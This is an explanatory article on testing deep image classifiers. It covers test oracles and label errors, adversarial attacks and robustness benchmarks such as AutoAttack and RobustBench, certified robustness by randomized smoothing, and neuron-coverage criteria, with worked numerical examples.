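# Testing deep neural networks with generated and adversarial inputs, and why the results depend on correct labels

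## What it takes to call a network's output wrong

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the network instead of writing rules by hand. Many are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one category from a fixed list. To train a classifier, developers collect many examples, label each with the category they want, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the outputs match most of the labels. Testing a classifier means looking for inputs on which it returns the wrong category. Researchers have written programs that generate thousands of candidate inputs. But a tester needs something to compare an output with before calling it wrong, and nobody has yet recorded the correct category for a newly generated image.

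### A classifier and its accuracy

A trained classifier $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns a category $f(x)$. The standard example uses ImageNet, a large collection of internet images that crowd workers sorted into categories. The 2012 edition, which became the reference for the field, has 1,000 categories, with more than 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation during development and 100,000 for the final test (Liem and Panichella, 2020, *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*). Each image has exactly one recorded category. A typical network returns a probability for each of the 1,000 categories, and $f(x)$ is the category with the highest probability.

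Developers keep some images out of training, because a network can do well on images it has already processed and badly on new ones. These held-out images form the test set (for ImageNet, researchers commonly use the 50,000 validation images). If the test set has $m$ images $x_1, \dots, x_m$ with stored categories $y_1, \dots, y_m$, accuracy is the share on which output and stored category match:

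$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

In *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), Zhang, Harman and colleagues define a model's correctness as the probability that its output matches the true label for an input drawn from future data. Accuracy approximates this probability, which nobody can compute, by using past images in place of future ones and recorded labels in place of true ones.

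### Output, recorded label and correct answer

The output $f(x)$ is what the network returns for an input $x$. The recorded label $y$ is the answer stored with $x$ in a dataset. It can differ from the correct answer $O(x)$, which is the output that a competent person or a reliable measurement would assign to $x$. The literature often calls $O(x)$ ground truth.

ImageNet has separate categories for cranes that are birds and cranes that are machines. If a photograph of the bird is labeled as the machine, a test that relies on that label will count "bird" as an error and "machine" as correct.

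*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten widely used datasets were wrong. It used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels, which people then reviewed. In the ImageNet validation set it counted 2,916 errors, about 6 per cent. If each of those images has a single correct answer other than the recorded one, a classifier that was right every time would score 94.2 per cent. In ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, the wrong labels distorted the models' scores, but removing or correcting them did not change the models' ranking.

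Liem and Panichella used models' predictions to look for doubtful labels. They ran four well-known networks on the 50,000 validation images and found 2,269 for which none of the four had the recorded label among its five most probable categories. They argue that when several strong models miss a label in consistent ways, the label itself is suspect. Some categories also overlap in meaning, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or "tub" and "bathtub". A recorded label can therefore be wrong, or it can be one of several reasonable answers.

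### The test oracle and the oracle problem

In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is right or wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey that draws on 694 publications, dates the term to 1978. It formally defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of a system's test inputs and outputs and returns true or false. The function may be partial, meaning it returns nothing for some records.

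They contrast this with an ideal oracle, $G$, which covers every case and is always right, but they add that nobody can know $G$ except in trivial cases. An actual oracle $D$ is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle causes a tester to miss errors, while an incomplete one produces false alarms. The mislabelled crane makes the test set both unsound and incomplete as an oracle, because comparing the network's output with $y$ accepts the wrong answer, "machine", and rejects the right one, "bird".

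The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. How hard it is depends on the program. A tester can give a sorting program any list of numbers, even a randomly generated one, and check that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it and that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. These two conditions fully specify correct output, so the tester does not need to prepare the answer for any list. Barr and colleagues give an even simpler example, a program that squares its input, where the formula $o = i^2$ is enough to check the output for every possible input.

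In image recognition, nobody has written a rule that specifies which arrangements of pixel values show a crane. If somebody had, developers could use that rule instead of training a network. Elaine Weyuker described the general problem in 1982, using the term "non-testable programs" for programs that people write to find answers they don't already have. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), which deals with datasets for evaluating language models, states that often the only way to know whether an output is right is to redo the system's work.

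A person can usually label a photograph correctly at a glance, but labelling a hundred thousand of them is a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues note that companies commonly buy labels from specialist firms, at considerable expense, and that unreliable oracles make false alarms far more common in machine-learning testing than in ordinary software testing. Labelling is harder in some other fields. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a paper on automated testing of neural networks, gives the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it.

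Liem and Panichella observe that one could argue there is no oracle problem as long as developers train and evaluate on images from a labelled dataset, since the dataset already gives the desired output for each image. The problem returns as soon as developers use an input from outside the dataset, because the dataset has no label for it.

### Robustness and stability

Much of the work on generated inputs concerns robustness, the degree to which a system keeps functioning correctly when its inputs or surroundings get worse. Zhang and colleagues take this definition from the IEEE's glossary of software engineering and measure robustness as the difference between a system's correctness before and after a perturbation, which is a change to its data or its parts. A smaller drop in correctness means a more robust system. A classifier that is right on 90 per cent of clear photographs and 70 per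 cent of the same scenes in fog drops 20 points, and calculating both percentages requires knowing the correct answer for each photograph.

The same survey also gives a narrower definition, which researchers use for very small, deliberately chosen changes. A classifier is locally robust at an input $x$ if no change up to a fixed size $\varepsilon$ alters its output:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

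The double bars measure the distance between the original and the changed input, for instance the largest change to any single pixel. Neither $y$ nor $O(x)$ appears in the formula. The condition is better called stability, because it only requires the output to stay the same, whether or not it was right. A program that returns "crane" for every image meets the condition at every input and for every $\varepsilon$, but on a test set with a thousand equally frequent categories it is right once in a thousand times. Robust accuracy, a common score in research on adversarial attacks, accounts for this by counting an input only if the output is stable and also matches the recorded label.

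### Existence, frequency and the single case

Someone who asks whether a network works may want to know whether it ever fails, how often it fails, or whether its current output is wrong, and each question requires different evidence.

One confirmed example is enough to show that a failure exists. Pei and colleagues describe a driving network of Nvidia's DAVE-2 design that correctly steered left for one picture of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy. A person needs to look at only this pair of pictures to agree that something is wrong.

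How often a network fails in use depends on the inputs it receives there, so even a large collection of failures found by searching is little help in estimating that rate. DeepXplore generated thousands of test inputs that its developers counted as causing erroneous behaviour in 15 networks, at an average of about one a second on an ordinary laptop. That speed measures how good the search is. A program that searches for failures will find many whether the network fails rarely or daily in use. Estimating the failure rate requires inputs that represent actual use, together with their correct answers.

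After testing has ended, the question is whether the network's current output is wrong. A failure rate of 1 per cent does not identify which image in a hundred the network gets wrong, and a label that arrives a week later is too late to help a driver. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, components that accept or flag a network's outputs while it is in use. Zhang and colleagues class this as online testing. They contrast it with offline testing, which is done before release on historical data that usually does not fully represent future data.

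### An argument about labels

How far can testing go without correct answers? A short argument says not far:

1. A failure is a difference between $f(x)$ and $O(x)$.
2. A newly generated input arrives without $O(x)$.
3. The tester must therefore copy the answer from a seed (the existing input from which a generator made the new one), read it from a simulator or a generative model, compare several models, check a relation between outputs, or ask a person.
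4. All of these except asking a person rest on an assumption that only human judgement or independent measurement can check.
5. So claims of correctness under test rest on labelled ground truth.

The first premise is stricter than common practice. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, present a generator that makes variants of a seed image. They count a variant as revealing a fault if the network's output differs from its output on the seed, or if two networks disagree about the variant. They describe both criteria as widely adopted, but say they do not treat a changed prediction as a definitive error. Under the first premise, a changed prediction is an error only when the new output differs from $O(x)$.

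Some inputs have no single correct answer. A photograph can show both a castle and its stone wall, or an animal that falls under two overlapping categories. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that researchers, with the help of ecologists, reviewed 13,450 ImageNet images, mostly of wild animals. They found that many of the 269 categories were ambiguous or overlapping and that 12 per cent of the labels were wrong. A test can allow for several correct answers by making $O(x)$ a set of acceptable answers and counting any output outside it as a failure, but someone still has to decide which answers belong in the set.

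There is some evidence that choosing a sensible test input is easier than working out the correct output, even when the test is for ordinary code. In *Nexus* (2025), researchers had a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, write complete tests from descriptions of programming tasks, then examined the faulty tests by hand. On HumanEval, a standard set of such tasks, 88.89 per cent of the faulty tests had a sensible input but the wrong expected output. On five other sets, the figure was between about 80 and 91 per cent. The study was small and preliminary, and the exact shares may not hold for stronger models.

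Some behaviour, such as a crash, is wrong for almost every program and input, so a tester can recognise it as a failure without any $O(x)$. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle. It is an objection to the third premise and has worked well for ordinary software, but it helps little with a classifier. Duan and colleagues point out that a network does not crash on a meaningless image, because it assigns a category to any image of the right size.

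Calling an output wrong depends mostly on the fourth premise. A tester who copies the seed's label assumes that the change left the correct answer alone. Pei and colleagues note that this confines the method to tiny, invisible changes unless someone inspects the results. A tester who checks a relation, for instance that a darker picture of a road calls for the same steering, assumes that the relation holds for the correct answers. A tester who compares several models assumes that they do not share their mistakes. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), a study of automatically written tests for programs, does not treat unanimity among a panel of accepted programs as proof that their answer is correct, since all of them may contain the same hidden defect.

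A simulator can supply correct labels for the images it generates because it has a description of each scene, but Attaoui and Pastore (2025) found in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* that simulators typically supply labels only for the task they were built for. A driving simulator gives the position of the middle of the lane, so a tester can see when the car leaves the lane. PANGU, which space companies use to render planets and asteroids, cannot directly produce a map of which pixels show rock and which show sand.

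Attaoui and Pastore guided their search for failures with signals that don't require correct answers, such as whether the network's output stays consistent when the image is flipped. On a network that labels terrain in pictures of Mars, this search found failures about as severe as those found by a search that used correct answers, which is encouraging for testing without labels. However, they could make this comparison only because their custom-built Mars simulator produces the correct terrain maps.

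The best reply to the fourth premise is that if two classifiers return different categories for an image that has exactly one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, and we can know this without looking at the image. This proves that a failure exists, but not which classifier is wrong. It doesn't help when the two agree, and a claim of correctness has to cover those cases too.

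## Adversarial examples: searching near a labelled input for an error

The most studied way to make a network fail is to slightly change an image that already has a label. The tester gives the changed image the same label as the original, and counts an error if the network classified the original correctly but puts the changed image in a different category. Nobody has to look at the changed image, so testers can produce many labelled tests with little effort.

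### Adversarial examples and threat models

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by applying a small, well-crafted perturbation to a real one so that a network gives the wrong output. For example, a network may correctly label a photograph as a panda but label an altered copy as another animal, even though people cannot tell the two images apart.

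Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They had expected networks to cope with small perturbations, because they assumed that a small perturbation cannot change the category of the object in a picture. But they found that they could change a network's prediction at will with perturbations too small to see. Many of the perturbed images also misled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on different pictures. Testers still make the same assumption when they copy the seed's label to a perturbed input, although a perturbation can be small by the usual measures and still change the correct label.

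*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that the first attacks were so slow that training networks on adversarial examples was impractical. It proposes a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step.

A threat model specifies what an attacker may know and change. A white-box attacker has the network's weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Most tests also set a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the perturbation $\delta$, and the limit depends on which norm measures that size. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

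On CIFAR-10, with colour values scaled to the range 0 to 1, the usual limits are 8/255 for $L_\infty$ and 0.5 for $L_2$. Image files store colour values from 0 to 255, so the $L_\infty$ limit lets every value change by up to 8 levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, and changing all of them by 8 levels gives an $L_2$ size of about 1.74. The $L_2$ limit of 0.5 is therefore much tighter for changes spread over the whole image, but it allows large changes to a few pixels.

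### Where the label enters an attack

Training relies on a loss $L(x, y)$, a number that is high when the network gives category $y$ a low probability for input $x$. Developers adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

No formula gives the best $\delta$ for a deep network, so attackers approach it in steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, although here the steps go uphill. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, one step has the form

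$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x + \delta_t,\, y))\big)$$

and works as follows:

1. Run the network on the current image $x + \delta_t$ and calculate the loss against $y$. The label enters here and nowhere else.
2. Calculate the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value increases. Keep only its sign, plus or minus.
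3. Move every colour value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
4. Apply the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$, which trims any change larger than $\varepsilon$ back to $\varepsilon$.

The attacker must also keep the image valid by trimming any value outside the range 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. Suppose a colour value is 120 in the seed, $\varepsilon$ is 8 levels, $\alpha$ is 2 and the change so far is +7. If the gradient is positive, the step makes the change +9, the projection trims it to +8, and the new value is 128.

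The fast gradient sign method takes the same step once, from the unchanged image and with $\alpha = \varepsilon$. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates for this attack of around 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet, for limits between 2 and 32. A larger limit generally makes the attack succeed more often and makes the change easier to see, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

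Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that their method succeeds because networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes in the right directions add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation. A common type of network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The seed and its adversarial copy lay in different regions, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. The original explanation is therefore at best incomplete. The result also fits the practice of taking many small steps, since the best direction can change along the way.

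### A three-number example

A small linear classifier shows all of this without approximation. It multiplies three numbers by the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), adds the results to get a score, and returns "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. For the input (0.4, 0.6, 0.3), the score is 0.20 − 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.08, so it returns "positive".

Suppose the recorded label is also positive and the $L_\infty$ limit is 0.1. To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score. They do this by lowering the first and third numbers by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1. The new input is (0.3, 0.7, 0.2), its score is 0.15 − 0.21 + 0.04 = −0.02, and the output changes to "negative". The score has dropped by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × 1.0, which is the largest drop the limit allows.

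With thousands of inputs instead of three, this sum can become large even if every weight is small. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes this argument, which Goodfellow and his colleagues used to show that a plain linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

The result also depends on the norm. With the same limit of 0.1 measured in $L_2$, the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.1 times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or about 0.062. The score stays above zero, so the classifier is stable at this input under this threat model, though not under the previous one.

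Suppose that the recorded label was wrong and the correct answer was "negative". The classifier's original output was then an error, and the perturbation corrects it, but a tester working from the recorded label still reports a successful attack. With the correct label, the tester would count the input as a failure before any perturbation, and the same attack method would push the score up to 0.18.

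An attacker can also use the network's own prediction $f(x)$ in place of the recorded label $y$. In the example, this produces the same perturbation and the same flip, whichever answer is correct. The flip shows that the output is unstable at this input, but we cannot tell whether the perturbation caused an error or corrected one. If no perturbation flips the output, we learn only that the output is stable.

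Training methods use such label-free attacks. TRADES, one of the methods that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare in *PRBench*, searches for the perturbation that moves the network's output probabilities furthest from those for the unchanged image. This search does not use $y$, but the TRADES loss also has a separate term that compares the output for the unchanged image with the label.

### Robust accuracy and the strength of the attack

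For a test set of $m$ labelled images, robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

The zero perturbation is among those allowed, so an image that the network gets wrong to begin with never counts.

Nobody can try every perturbation. If an attack finds one that makes the output differ from $y_i$, the image fails. If the attack finds nothing, the image might be robust, or the attack might have missed a perturbation that works. Testers count such images as robust, so a score from an attack can be too high but never too low. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, observe that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack.

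Testing with only one attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. One network in PRBench, a ResNet-18 trained on random perturbations with extra weight on the worst of them, scored 41.79 per cent on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step gradient attack. Its score fell to 33.45 per cent with twenty steps, and to 0.0 per cent against an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses a different loss.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that leading researchers had made this kind of mistake repeatedly. They examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise of little use to an attacker. This stops a gradient attack from finding adversarial examples but does not remove them. The three researchers adapted their attacks to each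 design and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. One of their techniques replaces the component that blocks the gradient with a smooth substitute when calculating the direction of the attack's next step.

Some studies report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, which also requires labels. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) tested video classifiers on 100 clips of human actions and calculated the rate only over clips that a model had classified correctly before the attack. The accuracy of the model that did best on unchanged clips fell from 86.73 per cent to an average of 26.98 per cent across the attacks. The most robust model started lower, at 79.96 per cent, but kept 40.38 per cent. With only 100 clips, small differences between models mean little, but a gap of 13 points is harder to attribute to chance.

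### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make weak evaluations less common. It runs four attacks in sequence, none of which the tester has to tune, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size and maximize different loss functions. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the output. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so hiding them is not enough to stop it.

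*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models, and that the robustness of many had been overestimated by more than ten percentage points. Croce then worked with others on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models using AutoAttack. The paper that introduced it, *RobustBench*, states that AutoAttack had improved on almost all of the original evaluations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (June 2026) still described AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable evaluation.

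When the set of attacks is fixed, developers may build defences that resist only those four attacks. RobustBench therefore restricts which models it accepts. For example, a model may not use randomness or run an optimisation loop while making a prediction, because such designs often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. RobustBench also accepts attacks adapted to a particular model, and it ranks models by the lowest score anyone has demonstrated.

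The RobustBench leaderboard shows why these extra attacks are necessary. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All scored 18.50 per cent under AutoAttack, but more restarts of two of AutoAttack's component attacks lowered this to 7.40 per cent. A network containing a neural differential equation scored 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but 64.20 per cent on adversarial examples made on the ordinary network it was based on. MeanSparse, a component added to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal signals, took a leading model to 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack. Replacing the component with a smooth substitute in the attack's gradient calculations, a technique Athalye and his co-authors had used, lowered this to 73.10 per cent.

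### Proofs by randomized smoothing

One can try to prove that no harmful perturbation exists instead of searching for one. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), does this for $L_2$ perturbations. It builds a new classifier $g$ from an existing classifier $f$. To classify $x$, one adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of $x$, runs $f$ on each copy, and returns the most frequent category.

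If $f$ returns the winning category with probability $p$ greater than one half, then $g$ returns the same category for every perturbation with an $L_2$ size below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, the tester estimates $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

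For the three-number classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$, about 70 per cent of the noisy copies have a positive score. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.70)$ is about 0.52, the certified radius $R$ is about 0.13. Here $R$ exactly equals the $L_2$ distance from the input to the nearest point where the score is zero. For deep networks, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance.

Calculating $R$ requires no label. If the correct answer is "negative", the same calculation proves that the classifier will return the wrong answer for every perturbation smaller than 0.13. Researchers turn radii into a score called certified accuracy, which is the share of test images for which $g(x) = y$ and $R$ is at least some chosen size. Calculating this score requires the label of every test image.

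An attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and a proof gives a lower limit, and the two are occasionally close. RobustBench lists a small five-layer network from 2020, built for a different method of proof, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack gives it 32.64 per cent, so its true robust accuracy, measured against the recorded labels, lies between these two figures. The tradeoff is low accuracy on unchanged images, of which the network classifies only 44.73 per cent correctly.

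### Robust and clean accuracy in 2026

As of April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, for $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255, had a clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent and a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent. For about one test image in five, it gave the recorded label on the original image but a different label after an attacker changed each colour value by at most 8 levels. An ordinary network on the same list scored 94.78 per cent on clean images and 0.0 per cent under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the top model scored 75.22 per cent on clean images and 42.66 per cent under attack.

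Progress has been slow. The top score on the CIFAR-10 list was 65.87 per cent in late 2020 and has risen by fewer than eight points in the more than five years since. The newest models on the list date from 2024. The leading models rely on adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to give the recorded label for the perturbed images. They also use a great deal of data, and the CIFAR-10 leader trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported a gain of 11.4 points over the previous $L_\infty$ record from training a large model on a far bigger collection of images.

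Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, and papers seldom report by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated the loss for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench lists by subtracting a reference accuracy from each model's clean accuracy. It repeated this with several references, including the best ordinary model on record and an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture.

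| RobustBench list | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Gap to best ordinary model (points) | Gap to similar architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −17.88 | −8.52 |

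Comparing robust models with ordinary models of similar architecture is a fairer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training than comparing them with the best ordinary models, which often use better designs or far more data. For 94 models, however, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the same architecture and used a related one. Counting only exact matches shrinks the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.47 to 13.96 points, but leaves just ten models. The averages also include models from as far back as 2018. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the $L_\infty$ list average 93.65 per cent on clean images, about six points below the best ordinary model.

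Bunzel names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10 because he uses the AutoAttack scores. RobustBench ranks the same model second, based on its score under the adapted attack.

### Measuring more than one perturbation size

All of these scores are for a single value of $\varepsilon$, and a different value can change the ranking. Scionis and his co-authors use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image. For the three-number example with a positive label, this smallest distance is 0.08 under $L_\infty$. Once an attack has found a distance for every test image, the tester can calculate robust accuracy for any $\varepsilon$ as the share of images with a distance greater than $\varepsilon$. Finding these distances requires labels, because misclassification means an output other than $y$, and an image the network already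 misclassifies has a distance of zero.

No single attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image, so they combined several and kept the smallest one any of them found. They used an algorithm to set how much computing each attack got, within a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. They ran this algorithm on 17 robust models and tested its selection on 13 others, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet for each model.

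At the standard $L_2$ limits and with the largest budget, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, giving robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3 per cent under AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent under the new combination. Under $L_\infty$, the norm most researchers focus on, AutoAttack remained ahead by 0.2 points on average. The new combination contains only gradient-based attacks, so its results are unreliable for defences that hide their gradients, which Square Attack can still test.

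Their rankings give a stronger reason to test at more than one limit. When they varied $\varepsilon$ in AutoAttack, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under $L_2$. Rankings also differed between norms. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under $L_\infty$ had a robust accuracy of 66.7 per cent at the standard limit for that norm, but only 7.8 per cent at the standard limit for $L_1$, which sums the absolute changes. A claim that one network is more robust than another should therefore specify both the norm and the range of perturbation sizes.

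### The share of perturbations that cause an error

Robust accuracy treats an image as a failure if one harmful perturbation exists, however rare. Someone who worries about an attacker needs this, but someone who worries about random noise in a camera may care more about how common such perturbations are. PRBench measures this with probabilistic robustness, the probability that the network still gives the label after a random perturbation:

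$$PR(x) = P_\delta\big[f(x + \delta) = y\big]$$

For the three-number classifier, if each number changes by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, one perturbation in 180 flips the output. If the input is labelled positive, it therefore fails the worst-case test but has a probabilistic robustness of 99.4 per cent.

Deep networks show the same contrast between adversarial and random changes. PRBench tested this on 229 models, covering seven datasets and ten architectures. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0.0 per cent under AutoAttack, but its average probabilistic robustness was 97.64 per cent for uniform random changes of up to 0.03, roughly the usual $L_\infty$ limit. This fell to 47.07 per cent when the random changes could reach 0.12. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained with projected gradient descent scored 46.34 per cent under AutoAttack, 99.63 per cent for the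 smaller random changes and 94.85 per cent for the larger ones. Its accuracy on unchanged images was 83.83 per cent, compared with 94.85 per cent for the ordinary network.

Zhang, Wang and their co-authors average probabilistic robustness only over images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation. The percentages for the two ResNets therefore describe different sets of images and don't reflect that the adversarially trained network misclassifies more clean images. The restriction also explains why the researchers can describe the measure as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged, even though their formula compares the output with $y$. For a correctly classified image, the original prediction is $y$, so both comparisons give the same result.

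They found that earlier code for a related score included images that the network had misclassified before any perturbation, and they corrected this in their own experiments. Their benchmark does not count a network as meaningfully robust for keeping a wrong answer under perturbation, which they call being "robustly wrong". In the three-number example, the classifier keeps its answer under 179 of every 180 random perturbations. If the correct answer is "negative", the classifier is wrong each of those 179 times, but a measure that only checked for unchanged outputs would still give it 99.4 per cent.

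## Coverage-guided test generation

An adversarial attack searches for an error close to one image. Thousands of such attacks can exercise the same small part of a network and miss failures elsewhere. A coverage-guided test generator tracks how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised and prefers new inputs that exercise more of it. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes how this approach has gained prominence as networks enter safety-critical uses. A tester can usually measure coverage without knowing the correct answers for the new inputs, but needs those answers to decide whether the network failed on them.

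### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during a set of tests. Testers of ordinary software measure it because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular large number, which random tests are very unlikely to hit. A coverage report would at least show that part of the program had never run.

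Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the network runs the same code for nearly every input. What it has learned is in its weights, and the code only multiplies and adds them. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100 per cent of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons.

Neurons are the basic units of a network. Each one combines the numbers it receives into a single output, which it passes on to neurons in the next layer. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore, counts a neuron as activated if its output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input. For a set of tests $T$ and a set of neurons $N$, it is

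$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \ \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Take a network with four neurons, a threshold of 0.5 and two test inputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Input B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Input A activates neurons 1 and 3, and input B activates neurons 1 and 2. Together they activate three of the four neurons, so coverage is 75 per cent. The calculation uses neither the correct answers nor the categories that the network returned, so coverage would be the same whether the network was right or wrong about both inputs. The figure also depends heavily on the threshold. With $t = 0.75$, only neuron 1 counts as activated and coverage drops to 25 per cent.

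In DeepXplore's experiments, a test set of 10,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, reached 100 per cent neuron coverage on networks that detect malware. The networks still misclassified between 3.5 and 3.9 per cent of the files, and finding these errors required labels.

### Multisection, boundary and surprise coverage

A neuron that has exceeded a threshold once may still behave differently at other values, so researchers have proposed finer coverage criteria. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan et al., 2020) defines the main ones and classifies them as structural or non-structural, depending on whether they track individual neurons.

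*k*-multisection coverage divides the range between each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data into $k$ equal sections. It measures the share of all sections, across all neurons, that at least one test input reaches. Suppose each neuron in the example had a training range from 0 to 1 and $k$ is 4. Together, inputs A and B reach one section each for neurons 1 and 4 and two each for neurons 2 and 3, so they cover 6 of 16 sections, or 37.5 per cent.

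Boundary coverage is the share of regions outside the neurons' training ranges that the tests reach. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest. Inputs A and B reach none. If a third input pushed neuron 1 to 1.2 and kept the others within their ranges, boundary coverage would be one region in eight, or 12.5 per cent. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions, so it would be one in four.

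Surprise coverage compares the network's internal response to a test input with its responses to the training data. The response is the list of outputs from one layer, treated as a point in space. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training points lie around the test point and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so a point in a sparse region gets a high score. The distance-based version is a ratio:

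$$\text{surprise}(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to } x_a}{\text{distance from } x_a \text{ to } x_b}$$

Here $x_a$ is the nearest training example in the category that the network predicts for $x$, and $x_b$ is the nearest example to $x_a$ in any other category. If the two distances are 2 and 4, the score is 0.5. The tester divides the range of scores up to a limit $U$ into sections, and coverage is the share of sections that contain the score of at least one test input.

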